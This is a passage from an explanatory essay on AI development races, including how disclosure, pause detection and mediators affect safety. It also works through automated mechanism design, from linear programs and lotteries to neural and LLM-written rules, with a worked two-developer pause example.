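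In this model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, replace that assumption with a degree of luck. Two states compete to build a technology such as advanced AI, and each one's performance $k$ is its capability minus its safety level. State $i$ wins with probability

$$\Pr(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{m k_i}}{e^{m k_i} + e^{m k_j}}$$

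where $e$ is now the usual mathematical constant and $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. At $m = 0$ the race is a coin toss. At very high $m$ the state with the higher performance almost always wins, as in the older model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is the most dangerous case only in decisive races. In the comparison they plot, the riskiest case switches from private to public information at $m = 6$, where a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the full range of safety. If the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by less than this, private information is the riskiest case and revealing capabilities makes the race safer.

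This is because a greater role for luck reduces corner-cutting faster in close races than in secret ones. Two states that know they are level respond strongly to how much a small advantage is worth, so both quickly stop cutting corners as $m$ falls from a high value. A state that can't see its rival, and knows that it is itself weak, has less reason to change its behavior, because a small change in $m$ barely affects its chance of winning.

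Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the Americans had 40 and the Soviets 4, so better information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the American satellite programme by showing the government that it was behind. These cases fit the model, but the researchers picked them as illustrations, so they are weak evidence that the model is right.

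Nobody has measured $m$ for AI, so it's hard to say which side of the switch AI is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect $m$ to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, which describes most new AI models fairly well. In a summary of the work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager tentatively favour public knowledge of capabilities in the early, uncertain stages of development, and warn readers against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

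### How quickly can a rival see a pause?

In the race models above, each side chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch each other and respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but thought such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

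In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that advance their technology until they decide to stop for good. Each company's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either keeps pushing the frontier forward, both risk a disaster that would end all profits. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both stop no later than the point at which neither would want to continue even if its rival stood still. A company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

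If detection is slow, the first company to stop loses ground while its rival carries on and the danger continues. If it is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither company ever stops and disaster is certain. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, this equilibrium exists only if detection takes more than 15 units of time on average, whereas an unrestrained race would end in disaster after an average of one. Companies that trust each other to be rational can apparently tolerate quite slow detection, at least when the danger is this high.

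Trust matters because a company may fear that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two units, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that every equilibrium ends in disaster if each company puts the chance of facing a rational rival below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, the companies may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 17%, the chance that two rational companies race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

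Faster detection can backfire because a company then loses less by continuing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. If both companies do this, neither stops. In the example, this happens only when each company puts the chance that its rival is rational between roughly 7% and 12%, so it looks like a narrow exception to the rule that faster detection helps.

In this model, each company needs to see whether its rival has stopped, but it doesn't need the rival's test results. An inspector could confirm that a training run has ended without publishing anything about the AI system.

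*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that companies can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, below the companies' top speed, and disaster is possible only when the most advanced model gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing at full speed is the only equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies. At an intermediate level, the companies may either race or keep pace with safety research, and when the danger is high, keeping pace is the only such equilibrium.

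Hidden internal models make this restraint harder to sustain. Suppose safety research advances at 40% of top speed and each company's new capabilities stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly switches from the safe pace to top speed gains 3.6 months of full-speed progress before its rival can notice. A longer lag between building a model and releasing it makes the switch more tempting. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a model earns nothing and endangers nobody until the company deploys it. This assumption probably understates the risk, since developers also use their strongest models internally.

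California's confidential summaries of internal-use risks don't solve this, because they give a developer no assurance that its rivals are keeping to a safe pace.

### How much slower would a common rule be?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the gap between racing and coordination. In the model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The developers share the risk of a catastrophe, and a developer that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize.

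| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by developer | 57% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

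Gan states that the inputs describe a scenario and are not estimates. The main ones, including the 18 months and the 75%, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the value of a head start so that racing developers would choose the speed that produces those two figures. The 69 months is a result, but an extreme one, because it requires developers to stop nearly all capability research. Gan's objective for the common rule also leaves out what customers would lose by waiting. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, a common rule would cut it to about 4%, so the direction of the finding is more reliable than its size.

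The model does show clearly why a developer races. It accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the cumulative risk (technically, the hazard) by at least

$$Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value and $\kappa$ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning it. With three developers, $r = 0.25\%$, $\pi = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.075$, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. Under a common rule, the developers accept a month of delay for a risk reduction of only 0.25%, because none falls behind the others and they count the whole risk. A racing developer counts only a third of the risk its own speed adds.

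The table also shows that if one alarmed developer slows to the common-rule pace, the other two slow down somewhat, but the industry gets only 27% of the safety gain it would get if all three adopted that pace.

Gan finds that the White House Accord would not slow this race, because it leaves each developer free to choose its speed. Audits could still reduce the risk by making developers work harder on safety. In the model, raising every developer's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if developers didn't respond by doing more capability research. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work.

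Gan also finds that if every developer published its capability research at once, all three would slow to the common-rule pace, because nobody could get ahead and each developer's research would move everyone closer to the same danger. This seems to contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues, but publishing research is different from publishing a score. A rival can learn from a score how close the race is, but needs the research behind it to catch up. Gan lists several ways real releases fall short: they come late, developers keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read them too. The model also leaves out people who would use the published research to do harm.

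### How people behave in a laboratory race

All of these models assume that companies calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead had pairs of people play a race for money. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step, while Unsafe moved a player forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

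Unsafe choices also created a risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying the race. The risk grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The analysis of later rounds covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions registered in advance. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The clearest pattern in the later exploratory analysis was that players copied recklessness. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

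The effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players in a pair had just chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was only just statistically significant ($p = 0.048$), and not significant without players' first-round choices ($p = 0.113$). The pattern didn't hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe.

The experiment provides little direct evidence about disclosure, because the researchers did not vary what players could see, and a player's Unsafe choices put only that player at risk of a setback. But if developers copy each other as these players did, publicising one company's shortcut could encourage others to take shortcuts too.

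### Warnings that rivals don't believe

So far, developers have wanted their models to look safe. A developer may also want to exaggerate a danger to scare a rival into slowing down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines two AI companies in this position. Each has a private early warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

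An invented example shows why the warning may fail. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and expects the first developer to issue a warning whenever it is. If the developer never exaggerates, a warning makes the rival certain. If it would also issue a warning half of the time when there is no danger, the rival's estimate rises only to

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5} \approx 33\%$$

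A rival that starts a safety project only when danger is more likely than not will ignore the warning, even if it is true. The paper similarly concludes that selective disclosure meant to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in the evidence. It also finds a trap in which companies, afraid of losing their place in the race, set their thresholds for acting so high that even a compelling warning doesn't lead them to act together.

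An actual accident might not persuade them either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, predicts that a limited disaster would change little unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm. Such a disaster could even speed up the race if a developer believes its own system is more likely than its rival's to be safe.

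According to the early-warning model, a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. But a company that can verify evidence about a frontier model probably has a model nearly as strong, so it is also the rival most likely to cut corners when it learns how close the race is.

### Who should see what?

The public could safely know which tests a developer has run and when. People could then draw conclusions when a developer doesn't report a result, while rivals would learn little about how strong its model is. Incident reports are also fairly safe to share among developers if someone first removes the details that would help an attacker, because a rival can avoid the same failure without learning how the model works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared incident reporting among its recurring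 priorities.

Rivals also need to know quickly whether a developer that promised to pause has done so. The Singapore document proposes research on hardware that would let companies prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information. If the hardware worked, it would provide the fast detection that companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need.

Test scores that reveal capability are the difficult case because publishing them may ease the race if one developer is far ahead but intensify it if the two are level. Nobody can tell which is true until someone has seen both results. This is the best argument for a *mediator*, a trusted third party that collects reports in private and announces only what the developers need to know. The mediator could also check the evidence behind a warning, so that a rival would not have to take the warning on trust or see the model.

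A mediator can also protect a developer that admits to a problem. In the earlier invented example, a developer gained 6 from a joint pause but lost 2 if it delayed alone, so it kept quiet when its rival had only a 20% chance of being alarmed. If a mediator calls a pause only when both developers report an alarming result, and otherwise keeps the reports secret, the developer never has to delay alone. It gains either 6 or nothing, which averages 1.2.

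Under secrecy, customers and the public can no longer draw conclusions from a developer's silence, and both developers must trust the mediator not to leak. Even without a leak, a developer that reports an alarming result and hears no call for a pause can infer that its rival is not alarmed, and may decide to speed up. The mediator could make this inference less reliable by sometimes calling no pause when both are alarmed, but it would then skip pauses that both developers wanted.

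## How does a computer search for a truthful mechanism, and what would it find for two developers?

The mediator in the last example called a pause only if both developers reported an alarming result. Other rules might do better, for instance by letting an alarmed developer pay a confident one to wait. In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to turn the search through all such rules into a standard optimisation problem. For two developers with two types each, the problem is small enough to solve by hand.

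### What the designer supplies and what the computer chooses

The designer supplies the setting (participants, types, outcomes, utilities and a prior) and an objective $g(\theta, o)$, which scores outcome $o$ when the participants' types are $\theta$. The objective could be the participants' total utility or could include the public's interest in safety.

The computer chooses the rule, which specifies what happens after every *type profile* the participants might report. A type profile is a list with one type for each participant. For each profile $\theta$ and outcome $o$, Conitzer and Sandholm use one unknown number, the probability $p(o \mid \theta)$ that the rule picks $o$ when the participants report $\theta$. Their 2002 paper leaves out payments and participation constraints. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's 2006 doctoral thesis, adds both, so the computer also chooses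 a payment $t_i(\theta)$ to each participant $i$ for each profile.

The computer looks for the probabilities and payments that make the expected objective as large as possible:

$$\max \; \sum_{\theta} \Pr(\theta) \sum_{o} p(o \mid \theta)\, g(\theta, o)$$

It may only consider rules that meet the truthfulness constraints. For dominant strategies there is one constraint for every participant $i$, every profile and every false report $\hat\theta_i$:

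$$\sum_{o} p(o \mid \theta_i, \theta_{-i})\, u_i(\theta_i, o) + t_i(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_{o} p(o \mid \hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})\, u_i(\theta_i, o) + t_i(\hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$$

The left side is what the participant gets by telling the truth and the right side is what it gets by lying. The participation constraint requires the left side to be at least 0, the value of the status quo. The probabilities for each profile must also add up to 1, and if no outsider puts in money, the payments must add up to 0.

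The designer has already fixed the utilities and the prior, so each expression is a sum of unknowns multiplied by known numbers. Problems of this form are *linear programs*, and commercial software solves them reliably. This form depends on the assumption of quasi-linear utility, because payments would not enter the constraints linearly if developers' utility were not linear in money.

In the dominant-strategy version, the prior appears only in the objective, so a designer with the wrong prior still gets a truthful rule, though perhaps not the best one. In the Bayesian version, the prior also appears in the truthfulness constraints, so a wrong prior can make lying profitable.

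### Why the computer uses lotteries

A regulator might find it strange to decide on a pause by lottery and insist on a deterministic rule, in which every probability is 0 or 1. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best deterministic rule is *NP-complete* under both standards of truthfulness, even with only two participants. No known method solves every large NP-complete problem in a reasonable time.

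The proof for dominant strategies starts from a well-known puzzle about a network of points and lines, which is to find a given number of points with no line between any two of them. The proof converts each such puzzle into a design problem with two participants, where each point is a possible type. A truthful deterministic rule can reach a certain level of welfare exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A computer that could always design the rule quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

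Lotteries remove this difficulty, because the probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1 and the problem becomes a linear program. For a fixed number of participants, the time to solve it grows only polynomially with the number of types and outcomes. Allowing lotteries can't make the best rule worse, since a deterministic rule is a lottery that picks one outcome with probability 1.

Conitzer's *Automated Mechanism Design* shows the difference in difficulty with solution times for random problems with four types per participant and four outcomes. With two participants, the software of the time found the best deterministic dominant-strategy rule in 0.02 seconds. With five participants, finding the best deterministic rule took almost 12 minutes, while finding the best rule with lotteries took 48 seconds.

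### Two developers and one possible pause

Suppose two developers can either both pause or both release. Compared with releasing, a joint pause is worth 6 to an alarmed developer and −4 to a confident one. Each developer is alarmed with probability 1/2, independently of the other. These numbers are invented.

| Test results | Probability | Value of a pause to developer 1 | Value of a pause to developer 2 | Total |
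|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both alarmed | 1/4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Only developer 1 alarmed | 1/4 | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Only developer 2 alarmed | 1/4 | −4 | 6 | 2 |
| Both confident | 1/4 | −4 | −4 | −8 |

Participation is voluntary, so no developer may end up below 0, whatever the test results or the outcome of any lottery. Any rule that meets this requirement, induces truthful reports and sometimes produces a pause Pareto-dominates the status quo.

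A good rule should clearly pause when both are alarmed and release when both are confident. The open question is how often to pause when the reports differ. If $q$ is the probability of a pause in that case, expected total welfare is

$$\tfrac14 \times 12 + \tfrac12 \times 2q = 3 + q.$$

**Without payments**, voluntary participation forces $q$ to 0, because a confident developer loses 4 from any pause. The best rule is then the mediator's, which pauses only if both developers report alarm and gives a welfare of 3. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy, because an alarmed developer that hides its result can only lose a pause it wants, and a confident one that fakes alarm can only cause a pause it doesn't want.

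Pausing whenever either developer reports alarm would raise welfare to 4, the maximum. Telling the truth is a dominant strategy here too, for much the same reasons. But a confident developer loses 4 whenever its rival is alarmed, so it would refuse to take part.

The natural fix is for the alarmed developer to pay the confident one 4 when their reports differ. The alarmed developer still gains 2 overall, and the confident one breaks even. But an alarmed developer can now profit by claiming to be confident. If its rival is also alarmed and says so, it gets a pause worth 6 by reporting truthfully, but the same pause plus a payment of 4 by lying, for a total of 10.

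The lie doesn't always pay, because if the rival reports confidence too, there is no pause. Suppose each alarmed developer reports honestly with probability $r$, so that its rival sees a report of alarm with probability $r/2$. On average, honesty earns an alarmed developer

$$6 \times \tfrac{r}{2} + 2 \times \left(1 - \tfrac{r}{2}\right) = 2 + 2r$$

and posing as confident earns $10 \times r/2 = 5r$. The two are equal at $r = 2/3$. In the equilibrium where both developers behave alike, each therefore hides an alarming result a third of the time. They miss some pauses that both wanted, and welfare is about 3.33 instead of the 4 that the designer expected.

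**With compensation and a lottery.** The designer can reduce the temptation by making a pause less certain when the reports differ. Let the rule hold a lottery with probability $q$ of a pause, and have the alarmed developer pay 4 only if the lottery picks the pause. When both are alarmed, the truth is worth 6 to each of them. Posing as confident is worth $6q$ from the pause and $4q$ from the payment, so the rule is truthful only if

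$$6 \ge 10q.$$

The largest possible $q$ is 0.6, which gives welfare of 3.6. The other three cases cause no trouble:

- An alarmed developer with a confident rival gains $0.6 \times (6 - 4) = 1.2$ on average by telling the truth, and nothing by posing as confident.
- A confident developer with an alarmed rival breaks even by telling the truth and loses 4 by faking alarm.
- A confident developer with a confident rival gets 0 by telling the truth. By faking alarm it would risk an unwanted pause and have to pay for it, for an average loss of 4.8.

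A more complicated rule could treat the developers differently. Let $q_1$ be the chance of a pause when only developer 1 is alarmed and $q_2$ the chance when only developer 2 is, and let developer 2 pay developer 1 an amount $s$ when both are alarmed. The constraints for two alarmed developers become $6 + s \ge 10q_2$ and $6 - s \ge 10q_1$. Adding them gives $q_1 + q_2 \le 1.2$, so the average chance of a pause can't exceed 0.6 whatever $s$ is, and no dominant-strategy rule can beat 3.6 without outside money.

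The same inequality gives the best rule without a lottery. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ must each be 0 or 1, only one of them can be 1, and welfare is 3.5. For example, the rule could let developer 2 buy a pause for 4 and give developer 1 no say. Such a lopsided rule can be optimal because the objective doesn't include fairness. Conitzer's *Automated Mechanism Design* has a similar example, in which a divorcing couple both want a painting. The best deterministic dominant-strategy rule without payments always gives it to the same spouse.

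**With the Bayesian standard.** The designer can get closer to 4 by requiring only that truth be best on average. An alarmed developer's rival is alarmed half the time, so honesty earns it $\frac12 \times 6 + \frac12 \times 2q = 3 + q$. Posing as confident earns $\frac12 \times 10q = 5q$. Truth is best if

$$3 + q \ge 5q,$$

so $q$ can be as high as 0.75, and welfare rises to 3.75. The improvement relies on the assumed probability of 1/2. A developer that has learned that its rival is alarmed would get 7.5 by hiding its own result and only 6 by reporting it.

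A public fund could close the remaining gap with outside money. The rule would pause whenever either developer reports alarm. If the reports differ, the alarmed developer pays 6, the confident one receives 4, and the fund keeps 2. If both report alarm, the fund pays each of them 4. An alarmed developer with an alarmed rival now gets 10 whether or not it tells the truth, so it has no reason to lie. The fund pays out 8 a quarter of the time and collects 2 half of the time, so it loses 1 on average.

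The Bayesian standard wouldn't make this any cheaper. When a confident developer's rival is alarmed, the confident developer loses 4 from the pause, and someone has to make up that loss. Half the time, an alarmed developer that posed as confident would get the same money and a pause that it values 10 higher. It therefore needs an average gain of at least 5 to report honestly. Each developer is alarmed half the time, so the two together need 5 on average, but the pauses create only 4. The piano sale in the first section involved the same conflict between efficiency, voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

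| Rule | Average gain if alarmed | Average gain if confident | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause only if both report alarm | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only developer 2 can buy a pause, for 4 | 5 for developer 1, 2 for developer 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 60% chance of a pause if reports differ | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 75% chance of a pause if reports differ (Bayesian) | 3.75 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Pause if either reports alarm, with a public fund | 5 | 0 | 4, after subtracting the fund's loss of 1 |

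A confident developer gains nothing under any of these rules, so it has no reason to either refuse them or lobby for them. The designer could offer it more, but that would also make posing as confident more attractive. If the payment rose from 4 to 5, the chance of a pause in the dominant-strategy rule would have to fall from 60% to about 55%.

### How fragile is the solution?

Linear programs usually have their best solution at a point where some constraints hold with no slack. Under the 60% rule, an alarmed developer with an alarmed rival gets exactly 6 whether it reports truthfully or poses as confident. If it actually values the pause at 5, it gets 5 from reporting truthfully and 5.4 from posing as confident. A cautious designer would therefore choose a lower probability. At 50%, welfare falls only from 3.6 to 3.5, and truth remains a dominant strategy for any alarmed developer that values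 the pause at 4 or more.

The lottery creates a second weakness. Suppose one developer is alarmed, the other is confident, and the lottery picks a release. The alarmed developer would still gain 6 from a pause and the confident one would lose 4, so both could benefit from a private deal to pause anyway. If they expect to make such deals, a pause becomes certain whenever reports differ, and an alarmed developer is again tempted to pose as confident. The designer would have to ban these deals and so enforce a release that both developers would rather avoid, which a safety regulator would find hard to defend.

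The search may also produce rules that waste something valuable on purpose. In the divorce example, the best deterministic rule under the Bayesian standard burns the painting if both spouses claim to be strongly attached to it, because the threat discourages exaggeration. The rule for the two developers can't include anything so drastic, because both must be willing to participate in every outcome, but the missed pauses in the lottery serve the same purpose.

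The closest published parallel is probably another example in Conitzer's chapter, where two people decide whether to build a bridge that costs 6. The first values it at 1 or 10, and the second at 2 or 11. When the first has the low value and the second the high one, the best dominant-strategy rule builds the bridge with probability only 0.67, even though its combined value of 12 exceeds the cost. If the rule built it more often, the first person could gain by claiming the low value when the high one is true and leaving the second to pay. Under the Bayesian standard, the best rule builds the bridge whenever it is worth the cost, without outside money. That removes the whole loss, whereas in the two-developer example the Bayesian standard removes only part of it.

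### From four profiles to a trillion

The two-developer problem has four type profiles. Three developers with ten types each have $10^3 = 1{,}000$ profiles. Each developer could tell nine different lies in each profile, so dominant strategies require $3 \times 1{,}000 \times 9 = 27{,}000$ truthfulness constraints. The Bayesian standard requires only 270, because it averages over the rivals' types. Either version is easy to solve. Conitzer's random problems with five participants had slightly more profiles, and two decades ago the software solved them in under a minute when the mechanism could use lotteries.

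The search becomes difficult when a type has several parts. Suppose each developer reports four scores, such as those for cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and loss of control, and each score has ten levels. Each developer then has $10^4$ possible types, and three developers have $10^{12}$ possible profiles. Storing one number for each profile would take about 8 terabytes, and there would be about 30 quadrillion truthfulness constraints.

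A designer can sometimes avoid this. If the only question is whether to pause or release, and the designer cares only about the developers' total welfare, the four scores can be replaced by one number, the developer's gain or loss from a pause. The problem then has only ten or twenty types again. The large version is necessary if the rule can impose different restrictions for different dangers, or if the public's interest depends on each score separately.

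Research on auctions shows how large a problem linear programs can handle in practice. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, used a linear program for an auction with two bidders, three items and five possible values for each item. The program had about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. In a test with two bidders and two items, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, could solve the program exactly with ten possible values per item but not with twelve.

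Test scores may also be continuous, but a linear program needs a finite list of types. The designer could round each score to the nearest listed one, but a developer may then gain by shifting its report across a rounding boundary. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a 2025 survey by Curry, Fan and colleagues with the same title as Conitzer's chapter, notes that rounding breaks exact truthfulness. Some methods repair such rules with limited loss, but those the survey describes work for the Bayesian standard.

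### Searching with neural networks

Curry and colleagues divide the field into linear programming, methods based on learning theory, and *differentiable economics*, which uses neural networks (formulas with many adjustable numbers). The designer trains one network to turn the participants' reports into an outcome and payments, instead of storing a separate decision for every profile.

RegretNet, the system that Dütting and colleagues introduced, is the best-known example. They built some of the requirements into the network itself, so that it can never sell the same item twice or charge bidders more than the value they reported. They couldn't do the same for truthfulness with several bidders, so they measured each bidder's *regret*, the most it could have gained by lying:

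$$\text{regret}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\hat\theta_i} u_i\big(\theta_i; \hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i}\big) - u_i\big(\theta_i; \theta_i, \theta_{-i}\big)\right]$$

Here $u_i(\theta_i; \hat\theta_i, \theta_{-i})$ is the utility of a bidder whose type is $\theta_i$ but who reports $\hat\theta_i$. During training, the computer draws random types, searches for the most profitable lie, and adjusts the network to raise revenue and reduce regret. RegretNet took about nine hours on the problem that took the linear program 69 hours. It also found rules for five bidders and ten items, a much larger problem than anyone had solved by hand.

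The result is usually only approximately truthful. In the two-developer example, a network might assign a 65% chance to a pause when reports differ. An alarmed developer with an alarmed rival could then gain 0.5 by lying. This situation comes up a quarter of the time, so each developer's regret is only 0.125. The network would appear to achieve welfare of 3.65, which no truthful dominant-strategy rule can reach without outside money.

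Jiang and colleagues found this kind of overstatement. For two bidders and two items with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, RegretNet appeared to earn revenue of 0.908. They proved that no dominant-strategy truthful auction can earn more than 0.892. RegretNet's measured regret was only 0.001, so near-zero regret did not guarantee that a truthful auction could earn the reported revenue.

Jiang and colleagues give each truthfulness constraint a weight and add up the weighted constraints to prove a ceiling on what any truthful rule can achieve. The earlier proof that welfare can't exceed 3.6, which added the two developers' constraints, was a very small version of this method. A neural network chooses the weights. If it chooses badly, the ceiling is higher than necessary but still valid.

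Curry and colleagues describe two further dangers of approximate truthfulness. A small gain from lying may cause a much larger change in what participants report, and a network with low average regret may still let a few rare types, which the tests never sampled, gain a great deal by lying. The second danger looks especially serious for safety reports, because the rare type could be the developer with the most dangerous model.

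An older method, from *Constrained Automated Mechanism Design for Infinite Games of Incomplete Information* (Vorobeychik, Reeves and Wellman, 2012), has a similar weakness because it checks requirements such as voluntary participation only on a random sample of types. By their formula, about 300 samples without a violation are enough to be 95% sure that violations affect no more than 1% of cases. They conjecture that violations this rare seldom matter in practice, which may be true of auctions but is a poor assumption about catastrophic risks.

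Vorobeychik and colleagues point out that policymakers are more likely to adjust the numbers in an existing system than to replace it, and that the revelation principle may fail when only a few numbers can change. In one example, two people bid for a shared good and the winner compensates the loser by a formula with two adjustable numbers. The only truthful version leaves the winner ahead of the loser by 2/9 on average, while a version in which they don't bid their true values halves that gap. A regulator that can adjust only the length of a delay and the size of a fee might likewise do better with a rule under which developers predictably distort their reports.

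### Exact truthfulness from menus

One way to make a neural network's mechanism exactly truthful is to have the network generate a menu for each participant. The menu depends only on what the others report, and the participant gets whichever item is best for its reported type. Lying doesn't change the menu, so it can't get the participant a better item than the truth would.

The 60% rule for two developers is such a menu:

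| If the rival reports | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A certain pause, with no payment | A 60% chance of a pause, and 4 in compensation if it happens |
| Confidence | A certain release, with no payment | A 60% chance of a pause, for which the developer pays 4 if it happens |

If the rival reports alarm, an alarmed developer values both options at 6 and a confident one prefers the second. If the rival reports confidence, an alarmed developer prefers the second option and a confident one prefers the first.

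The hard part is making the menus compatible. Two developers can't share a joint pause if one has chosen a guaranteed pause and the other a guaranteed release, just as two bidders can't both receive the same painting. Wang, Jiang and Parkes solved this problem for auctions in *GemNet* (2024), the first exactly truthful general method for several bidders and several items. They train a network to produce menus that rarely conflict, then use a second optimisation to adjust the prices until no conflict remains. GemNet earned 0.876 in the test where RegretNet appeared to earn 0.908. That is within 1.8% of the best possible result, which Jiang and colleagues showed is at most 0.892.

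Truthfulness is simpler to guarantee when there is only one item. An auction can be truthful if a winning bidder would still win after raising her bid, as long as she pays the lowest bid that would have won. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) describes networks built so that raising a winning bid never makes it lose. After training, the computer discards the part of the network that estimated payments and calculates the correct ones. Even very small networks of this kind take a fair amount of computation to train.

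Nobody seems to have used these general methods to run an important real mechanism, and Curry and colleagues knew of no case in early 2025. Companies do use data to adjust individual settings. Yahoo, for example, raised its revenue by millions of dollars by optimising one parameter of its advertising auctions. Most research on neural networks also assumes access to hundreds of thousands of sample types. An advertising company could collect that many, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a designer would have to generate the samples from an assumed prior. The network would then learn any mistakes in that prior.

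### Rules written by language models

Even a correct rule may be hard to defend if nobody understands it. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, complain that a linear program may return "a giant inscrutable table of numbers", and neural networks are no easier to read. They have a language model write the rule as a short computer program. A separate program written by people corrects the rule wherever it would reward lying, and a simulation scores the result. The language model is then given some of the earlier rules and generates new ones.

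The correction can make the outcome worse. In a single-item auction, for example, it raises the winner's price until bidding higher could never turn a winning bid into a losing one. If the new price is more than the winner bid, nobody gets the item. The score includes this harm, so the search favours rules that need little correction.

Liu and colleagues tested their search on the revenue-maximising auction of a single item, which the economist Roger Myerson had derived in 1981. GPT-3.5-Turbo, already an old model, found Myerson's formula after about 200 rounds of trial and error. Newer models produced it in one or two rounds, but apparently by remembering it. Liu and colleagues point out that memory would help little with an unsolved problem. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) uses a similar evolutionary search, in which each candidate rule consists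 of code and a few sentences of explanation.

That work is part of the research on rules without payments, which may suit AI developers better if competition law or politics prevents them from paying each other. The standard problem is where to put a facility, such as a library, when everyone wants it close to their own home. If the homes lie along a line and the number of people is odd, putting the facility at the median reported location minimises the total distance to the homes, and no one can gain by lying about where they live.

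Three developers could choose the length of a joint delay in the same way. If they prefer delays of 0, 3 and 12 months, the delay is the median, 3 months. The developer that wants 12 months gains nothing by asking for 24, and the one that wants no delay can't shorten it, whatever it reports. The rule assumes that each developer likes a delay less the further it is from its preferred length. It also leaves the developer that wanted no delay worse off, so a regulator would need the power to compel participation.

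For more complicated arrangements, the best truthful rule is often unknown. *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs* (Rogowski and Dziubiński, 2026) studies rules that can choose a location on a road network by lottery. Language models were given the mathematical framework and developed procedures to search for good rules. A separate program then checked each rule with exact arithmetic, and either proved that it was truthful everywhere on the network or returned a case where it failed.

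They also calculated limits that no truthful rule can beat. For three people on a circular road, they found a truthful rule whose total distance is never more than about 10.7% above the minimum, and proved that every truthful rule must sometimes be at least 5.9% above the minimum. The gap between these figures is the most that a better rule could improve on theirs.

Separating the search from the check would be particularly useful for AI regulation, because the companies whose reports the rule would govern also own the strongest language models. A regulator might not trust one of those models to write the rule. With an exact check, the regulator could let any model propose a rule and rely only on the proof that the rule is truthful for the types and preferences the regulator has specified.

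## What if nobody knows how likely an alarming result is?

The two-developer example assumed that each developer gets an alarming result with probability 1/2. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this probability, the prior, for real AI models. How much this matters depends on the standard of truthfulness, because the prior always appears in the objective but appears in the constraints only under the Bayesian standard.

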